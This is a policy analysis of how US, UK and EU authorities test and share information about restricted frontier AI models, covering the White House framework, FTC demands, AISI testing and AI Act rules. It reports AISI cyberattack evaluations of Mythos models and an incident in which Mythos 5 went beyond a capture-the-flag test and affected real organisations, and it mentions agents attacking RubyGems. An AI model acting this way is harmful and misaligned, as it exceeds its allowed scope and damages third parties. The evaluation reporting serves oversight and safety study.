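The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework required by the June order. It didn't release the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

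There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold, and the tests may reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure. Officials could publish how long a review takes, who sees the results and how a company can challenge a decision, and this information would not help hackers.

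In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on the defence agencies that sponsor them, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies.

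Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would cost little and help foreign authorities too. If a power company had access because it met a published criterion, European officials could ask why a similar company in Poland didn't have it.

In the autumn the administration moved towards more cooperation with industry, reaching an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers and setting up a task force to carry it out. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could collect more technical detail than a government agency if its members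 trusted it. But its members would be the companies whose releases it was supposed to examine, and officials would learn only what it passed on.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, issued civil investigative demands in the AI industry in October 2026. These demands work much like subpoenas. The FTC can use them to require documents, written answers or testimony, and if a recipient refuses, it can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The recipient can first petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw it.

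This power has some advantages over the ones the European Commission used that autumn. The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant information, so it could question a partner as well as the developer, whereas Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information only from the model's provider. The FTC also doesn't have to show that anyone placed the model on a market, so it may be able to demand internal emails about a model that never left the company.

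To use this power, the FTC has to be investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, or unfair competition. A developer that told customers its model was safer than its own tests showed would be an obvious target, and one that used restricted access to harm a competitor might be too. The FTC would have a much weaker case for investigating a dangerous release that the developer had described honestly. It also isn't a testing body, so it is better placed to find out what a company knew than whether the company was right.

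### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to publish their reports in California and New York.

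The main effect of Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act on a case like Fable 5 would be to give the government a law written for AI to use when stopping a release, instead of export controls or requests. A company could then argue in court about what the law allows. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials now depend on companies to volunteer information, but under the act a company would have to show that it deserved approval. If giving a model to ten partners doesn't count as releasing it, a developer could run something like Project Glasswing for months without applying.

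The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn about a model while only the company's staff were using it, before anyone had to decide what counted as deployment or release. They could also hear the company debate which partners should get it. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may adopt the company's view, a risk that regulators with resident inspectors in other industries have had to guard against.

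The same draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company such as Hugging Face could then sue if another developer's agents broke into its systems, and the lawsuit could reveal internal records that no regulator had asked for. Liability might also make developers more careful about what they write down.

Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in less than eight months.

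## The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

Unlike the EU, the UK can't demand access to a model, and it has no leverage over the American companies that make most of the strongest ones. Yet its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview months before ENISA could test any Mythos model, and was free to measure how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's access depends on developers being willing to cooperate, and in September 2026 the White House showed that a foreign government can interrupt that cooperation with a request.

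### Why developers let AISI in

Only legislation could give AISI a legal right of access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Leading developers have nevertheless let AISI test models before release since it was founded in 2023.

Developers get something in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which a developer would rather learn about from a government tester than from an attacker. AISI can also back up a company's claims. Some journalists treated the Mythos Preview launch as a sales pitch, and results from a public body were harder to dismiss. *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with its predecessors.

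Testing models well requires skilled staff. AISI has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it much larger than the AI Office's safety unit. It pays less than private companies but has still recruited well, presumably in part because its staff can work on unreleased models from several rival developers, which no single company can offer. If so, losing access for long would deprive AISI of staff as well as information.

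### The evaluation of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is the capture-the-flag challenge, where a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

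These challenges test skills in isolation, but a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of this lead came from the three complete runs, which account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

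Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the prices Anthropic charged its partners, that would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit, so an attacker with more money would probably do better.

Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The increase could be partly luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. Both versions went by the same name, so an authority that had tested only the first would probably have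 underestimated the capabilities of the model partners might soon be using.

Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The April version of the model got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers, so its failure showed little about whether it could sabotage a power station.

The tests also couldn't show how Mythos Preview would fare against a well-defended target. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also given it initial access to the networks. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, and planned to build harder simulations with active monitoring and real-time response. The April result is therefore a much more direct warning for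 a town council with outdated software than for a large bank.

When AISI published its results, it advised organisations to install security updates, control who can log in, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a National Cyber Security Centre scheme that helps organisations protect themselves against common attacks. Neither the results nor the advice revealed an unpatched flaw, so AISI could publish both while most of Anthropic's own findings were still secret. The government later used frontier AI on its own systems. By October two pilots had helped it find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

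Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives for restricting it.

### The accident with Mythos 5

AISI's later tests show that its access was extensive and carried risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag test of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models. AISI deliberately left the internet connected, as was its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

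AISI published a report on 4 August and has stopped routinely allowing internet access in its cyber tests. Anthropic analysed the transcripts of all nine runs for what they showed about the model, and published the results in October alongside a separate report on AISI's website. A regulator relying on formal requests might have struggled to get that much help. But the accident shows that a public body can harm outsiders when it tests a model without safeguards, and a legal right of access would not have made AISI's test environment safer.

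### The dispute of September 2026

AISI did not get to test Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

A likely reason, reported by Politico on 24 September, is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

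A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". If that was already the policy in April, US testers must have finished with Mythos Preview quickly, since AISI published its results within about a week of the announcement.

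Anthropic had said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that the model was available only to certain US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

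It is less certain which other models AISI missed. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links all three to the White House request and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company confirmed this. AISI would also have lost less by missing these models than by missing Mythos 5.1, because it can test publicly available models as any customer can, although later and with the safeguards on. It could not test Mythos 5.1 this way.

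The White House reversed its request in October. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access without trouble from the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but the government didn't name them.

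Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least 32 days, counting from Kelly's report on 9 September. Anthropic replaces its restricted models every few months, so a month is much of the time when a test is most useful.

The reversal allows developers to share models with AISI but doesn't require them to, and the White House could make the same request again. Butcher, unlike the other accounts, calls the original request an order. The distinction may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had been forced to take two models offline in June.

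### The case for a legal right of access

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, argued that Britain should not rely on goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, identifies ten gaps in the country's rules on AI safety, including the lack of a statutory power to access models. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

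A right of access wouldn't settle such a disagreement, because AISI could prove that a model was dangerous and still have no power to restrict or halt its deployment. The MPs list this missing power as a separate gap, along with weak controls on how companies use unreleased models internally.

Voluntary testing in Britain has been fast and deep, though ENISA's experience shows that an agreement doesn't guarantee either. It is harder to judge how frank AISI can be, since it has the same reason as ENISA to be tactful. AISI did disclose the accident with Mythos 5, which embarrassed both AISI and Anthropic. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't know what the institute has chosen not to publish.

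On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. The government's main objection is that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, a warning from Reynolds reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Some evidence supports this. The opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that compares model releases in the UK and EU with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a law of that kind can't explain the UK's 7%. The difference of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better guide to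 how many releases such a law might delay or prevent, though it may have other causes.

The September dispute offers only limited support for legislation. Even if AISI had had a legal right to access Mythos 5.1, the US government would probably have prevailed, and it might also prevail over the EU in a similar conflict. A British law that applied only to models supplied in Britain wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, since only US organisations had it.

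A legal right would be more useful against a developer that sells in Britain but stops cooperating, perhaps after an unflattering report. If AISI could use it only after a developer refused to cooperate, companies that already cooperate would have little reason to slow down. Reynolds's worry would still apply to companies that don't, and Britain would have less leverage than the EU because its market is much smaller.

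### What the government is doing instead

The government is already legislating on a narrower subject, AI-related cyber incidents. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the protection of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

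Smith thinks the powers go much further, and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. Both descriptions could be accurate, since ministers may take a broad power and intend to use it narrowly.

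If Smith is right, the amendment could cover some partner-only releases. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing included power and water companies. If a British utility were among such partners, the law might apply to the model even without a public release.

Ministers have also considered stronger measures. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would examine how to identify and report near misses. These plans are compatible with Reynolds's position if the government wants incident reports and emergency powers but no general duty to submit models for testing.

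Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. Among other things, they suggest that AISI help set standards for British testing firms, which the national accreditation body could certify. This would help a hospital or power company choose someone to check the AI it buys, but it would do little for an authority that wants to examine a restricted model, because a certified firm would also need the developer's permission.

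## Sharing information between EU, national and foreign authorities

By mid-April 2026 AISI had measured how well Mythos Preview could attack a network, while most European cyber agencies had learned little from Anthropic. AISI published its results, so the other agencies could read them. But authorities can't publish most of what they learn about a restricted model. Whether they may share it with each other depends on the law they used to obtain it, what they promised the developer and sometimes what the US government allows.

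### Who holds the information in the EU

In the EU, most information about these models goes to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. According to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, each member state also appoints one or more market surveillance authorities to supervise AI systems. A Spanish authority can therefore investigate a recruitment tool, but it can't demand the Model Report for the model the tool uses.

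This saves developers from answering 27 national regulators and keeps scarce specialists together. But the authority that knows a faulty product best may be unable to see what caused the fault.

National governments follow the AI Office's work through the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The office provides the Board's secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote. The office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, and must tell it about any measures, such as a request for information, that the office takes after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The 27 governments can therefore find out that the Commission is looking into a model, but the Act does not entitle the Board to see the developer's documents. The Board may invite other authorities to its meetings when a subject concerns them, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's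 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Such an invitation would be a simple way to brief ENISA or a banking supervisor about a new restricted model.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to maintain confidentiality, protecting trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work under the Act, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

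Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules don't affect the authorities' existing rights and duties on exchanging information and "the dissemination of warnings". If the AI Office learned that a model could disable a common type of power station controller, confidentiality should not stop it from warning the member states. But Article 78(4) only preserves rights that exist elsewhere, so the office would need another legal basis to hand over a whole Model Report.

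Under the separate rules for incident reports, the provider of a high-risk AI system that causes a serious incident normally reports it to the authority in the country where it happened, and that authority must immediately notify the Commission. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the office first, and the office must forward the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If such a system from an American company with a legal representative in Dublin caused an incident in Vienna, the Act would guarantee that information only to the Irish authority.

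### How a national authority gets information about a model

The clearest route is Article 75(3), which lets a market surveillance authority ask the AI Office for information about a model when the authority can't otherwise finish investigating a high-risk AI system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, adopted in July 2026, rewrote much of Article 75 but left this paragraph unchanged.

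The Omnibus postponed the rules that such an investigation would enforce. Most requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A national authority can hardly use Article 75(3) before then, because it would have no requirements to check the system against.

Suppose that in January 2028 a Dutch company starts selling water utilities a safety system that stops their pumps when it judges that a fault or an intruder could contaminate the supply. The system runs on a restricted model from a Californian developer. In March it misses a real fault and then stops the pumps at two healthy plants. The investigation might go like this:

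1. On 3 April the Dutch authority asks the company for its documentation and test data, which it has a right to see. The company can show how it tested its own product. But it reaches the model through an API and doesn't know whether the developer changed anything in March.
2. The authority asks the developer, which replies that only the Commission supervises its model. The authority keeps the reply, because it must show that it made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself.
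3. On 2 May the authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request. It asks for a list of changes to the model since January and for any tests of how the model handles contradictory sensor readings.
4. The AI Office finds some of the test results in the Model Report. It doesn't have the list of changes, so it sends the developer a request under Article 91 and gives it two weeks to answer.
5. By 1 June, 30 days after receiving the request, the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant to whether the water system breaks the rules.

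The AI Office decides what is relevant. It would have good reason to leave out the developer's list of partners and its tests for biological weapons. But the Dutch engineers know the pumps better than the office's staff do, and might recognise the cause of the fault in a test result that the office considered unimportant. They can depend less on the office's judgment by describing more precisely what they need.

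Thirty days is also short if the office has to get the information from the developer first. The developer may ask for more time or fail to answer the first request, and the paragraph has no provision for a missed deadline by the office. The Dutch authority also gets only information, not an account it could use to test the model.

If the Californian developer had made the water system itself, the Dutch authority would still supervise it, because the Omnibus leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of most other systems made by the developer of the underlying model. A national authority that suspects such a system does not comply with the rules can ask the office to act. Under a more general provision in Article 88, national authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model.

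| What the authority asks for | When it can ask | Deadline | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a model, Article 75(3) | It can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it | 30 days | Whatever the AI Office considers relevant |
| Action against a system that the AI Office supervises, Article 75(2a) | It has good reason to suspect an infringement | Four months for the office to say whether it will act | News of major developments, but nothing confidential |
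| Use of the Commission's powers over a model, Article 88(2) | This is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks under the Act | None | The Act doesn't specify |

A developer could easily replace a restricted model before those four months were up.

None of these routes suits the most common use of a restricted model. A bank that uses Mythos 5.2 to scan its own code isn't selling a high-risk system, so its use gives a market surveillance authority no reason to ask about the model. A national cyber agency can't use these routes unless its government has also made it a market surveillance authority.

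### Cybersecurity agencies

ENISA has good channels for passing on what it learns. It provides the secretariat for the network that member states' cybersecurity incident-response teams use to exchange information. Whether it can use these channels for findings about a restricted model depends on the type of finding.

If ENISA used Mythos 5 to find a flaw in hospital software, it could presumably tell the software's maker and the national response teams, as it would with a flaw found by a person. Anthropic has let its partners share such findings with government agencies since May. It is less clear whether ENISA could send those teams its own assessment of how dangerous the model is, because neither ENISA nor Anthropic has published the terms of ENISA's access. National agencies would probably have to negotiate their own access if they wanted to check the assessment.

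ENISA's observations could also help the AI Office. If the model behaved differently from the description in its Model Report, the office could ask Anthropic to explain the difference. It could then use Anthropic's answer in an investigation, rather than rely on tests that the company had allowed for another purpose. The AI Act doesn't set up a specific channel for sharing these observations. ENISA has a permanent seat on the Act's advisory forum, but companies sit there too, so it is a poor place to discuss confidential test results.

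The Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI would help more with sharing practical lessons than with sharing evidence about developers. ENISA will support partnerships between public authorities, businesses and open-source communities, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission also plans a campaign to help maintainers fix the most serious flaws in important open-source projects.

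ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will run the plan's secure testing platform, which will include simulated environments. The platform is meant to teach operators in finance, energy, health, transport and public administration how to use AI safely. These lessons can be shared much more widely than a list of unpatched flaws. For example, a hospital in Portugal can learn from a test at a hospital in Finland which permissions to give an AI agent, without being told what the agent found there.

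The plan's Blueprint for access to restricted models could also make cooperation with other countries easier. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that it would serve as a basis for "cooperation and alignment with international partners". If several governments used the same security criteria, a developer would have less reason to negotiate with each from scratch.

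However, Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) points out that the plan consists mostly of recommendations. Better access for ENISA would also do little good if the agency didn't share the information. In September, iTnews' *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences* (2026) reported that weak sharing was keeping the EU from getting the full benefit of its cybersecurity investments.

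### Financial supervisors

The European Central Bank (ECB) learned in April of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in eurozone financial software, but it could do little more than call the area's banks together.

The AI Act lets financial supervisors get information from the AI Office as well as from banks. If a bank uses a high-risk system to provide financial services, for example to decide who gets a loan, the national financial supervisor normally acts as the market surveillance authority. It can then request information from the AI Office under the 30-day procedure. The Omnibus keeps such systems under the financial supervisor even when a bank has developed both the system and the model.

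Under Article 74(7), national authorities that supervise eurozone banks should tell the ECB "without delay" about anything they learn that may matter for its own supervision. For example, if a Spanish supervisor learns from the AI Office that hidden text in a loan application can manipulate a particular model, it should inform the ECB, which could ask other banks whether they use the same model.

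This route would not have helped in April, even if the high-risk rules had already applied. It starts with a high-risk AI system, whereas the problem in April was flaws that an AI had found in ordinary payment software. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on computer security in finance, banks must report major incidents to their supervisors, but a flaw that nobody has exploited isn't yet an incident. Banks can voluntarily warn their supervisors about serious threats, which was probably the best legal route available in April.

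The Bank of England is outside this system, so it would need an arrangement under the Act's rules on foreign authorities before it could receive confidential information from the AI Office.

### Agreements with other countries

Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" when necessary, provided they already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

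The word "regulatory" fits the Bank of England well, but not the bodies that know most about restricted models. AISI and CAISI test models but don't regulate them, and the NSA is an intelligence agency. The Commission could argue that "regulatory" should cover any public body with an official role in AI safety, but a developer that didn't want its Model Report sent to the US government would argue the opposite. New York's new AI office is closer to a regulator, though it would be odd if the Commission had a better legal basis for sharing information with a US state than with the federal government.

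US and EU authorities each have information the other could use. US officials have results from pre-release model tests, some of them classified, while the AI Office has the developers' Model Reports. In July Virkkunen said the Commission had discussed advanced AI and cybersecurity with its international partners, but she didn't name them. A formal exchange would need limits on how each side could use the other's information, because a company might write less frankly in its Model Report if it expected US officials to use the report when deciding whether to block its next release.

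Testing bodies find it easier to share methods than results. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The AI Office belongs to an international network of testing bodies that is developing common ways to measure what models can do. If two institutes run the same test, each can check the other's results without seeing confidential documents. But these agreements don't bind developers or the White House. In September, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US testers had finished.

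The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promises shared alerts about serious incidents. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

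Shared alerts could be useful. The public learned only in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May. An early alert would have let software companies in every country that signed the Paris Call check whether the agents had tampered with code they used. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice already have to report such incidents to the AI Office within days, so the Paris Call could matter more to countries without a similar rule. Its value will depend on who receives the alerts and whether companies send them in time to act. The absence of the United States is a serious weakness because developers have tended to tell the US government first.

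### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The US National Security Agency announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

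On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods.

The NCSC knew enough to vouch for the discovery but shared few details. It wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, it referred them to the NSA. The NSA's announcement had left unclear whether it was referring to research Anthropic published on 30 November about a theoretical attack on the newer methods. The NCSC said the discovery was separate from that research.

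British organisations got no new deadline. The NCSC still wants the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030, and stressed that this wasn't optional. It said there was no imminent danger, and *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office said the same. Banks still couldn't find out whether their own systems were affected.

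The case for this secrecy is strong. A software company can usually patch a flaw, so the convention of publishing after 90 days works reasonably well. But everyone who uses a weak encryption method has to replace it, which can take years. Publishing details of the weakness early would help attackers long before most users could protect themselves.

But the same reasoning doesn't show that only the US government should hear from the developers directly. Britain depended on the NSA, which decided what to tell it and when. Martin's article doesn't mention any EU body, though the US may have briefed European governments privately.

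The AI Act would probably not have required the companies to report the findings to the AI Office unprompted. The models were unreleased, so the companies may not yet have had to submit a Model Report, and a discovery that harms nobody isn't a serious incident. The office could still ask whether the models had passed the highest cyber tier in each company's safety framework, when the company realised this and who could use the models. If the companies argued that the Act didn't yet cover unreleased models, the office could ask whether the findings had changed the risk assessments for models already on sale. The companies could answer these questions without revealing how to carry out an attack.

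### Obstacles to sharing

Four obstacles come up repeatedly: trade secrets, unpatched flaws, contract terms and nationality limits.

Article 78 requires EU authorities to protect the trade secrets they receive, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle to sharing between them than developers may suggest. They are a bigger problem once the Commission tries to fine a company, because the company then has a right to see the evidence. Under the Commission's procedural rules, a limited number of the company's outside lawyers and technical experts may read almost the whole file. The Commission can withhold documents from them only in exceptional circumstances.

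Anyone who volunteers documents for a Commission case against a developer is treated as having agreed to their disclosure, so a partner that sends the Commission evidence should expect the developer's lawyers to read it. Correspondence between authorities is better protected, so a national agency can write more freely, although the Commission may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

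With unpatched flaws, the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of 27 national agencies had a 1% chance of leaking a list of flaws, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.99^27 ≈ 24%

That is an argument for sharing each flaw only with the countries that use the affected software, and for sharing how to block an attack instead of how to carry it out. It is a much weaker argument for withholding test scores like those AISI published for Mythos Preview, because an attacker can learn little from them.

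Contract terms matter most when an authority gets access by agreement. ENISA, for example, has to respect the conditions it accepted for Mythos 5. If the AI Office obtained the same information through a formal demand, EU law would set the limits on sharing it, not the developer. An agency that negotiates access should settle at the start which other authorities may see its results, because a developer will find it harder to refuse then than after a bad result.

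Limits on access based on nationality are the hardest for Europeans to remove. A rule like the US directive of June can stop an American developer from sharing a model with a European agency even when both want to go ahead.

A country that receives classified information from an ally can usually pass it on only with the ally's consent. If the NSA told a French or German agency which algorithms were weak, that agency might not be free to tell ENISA, which would then have to ask the US government directly.
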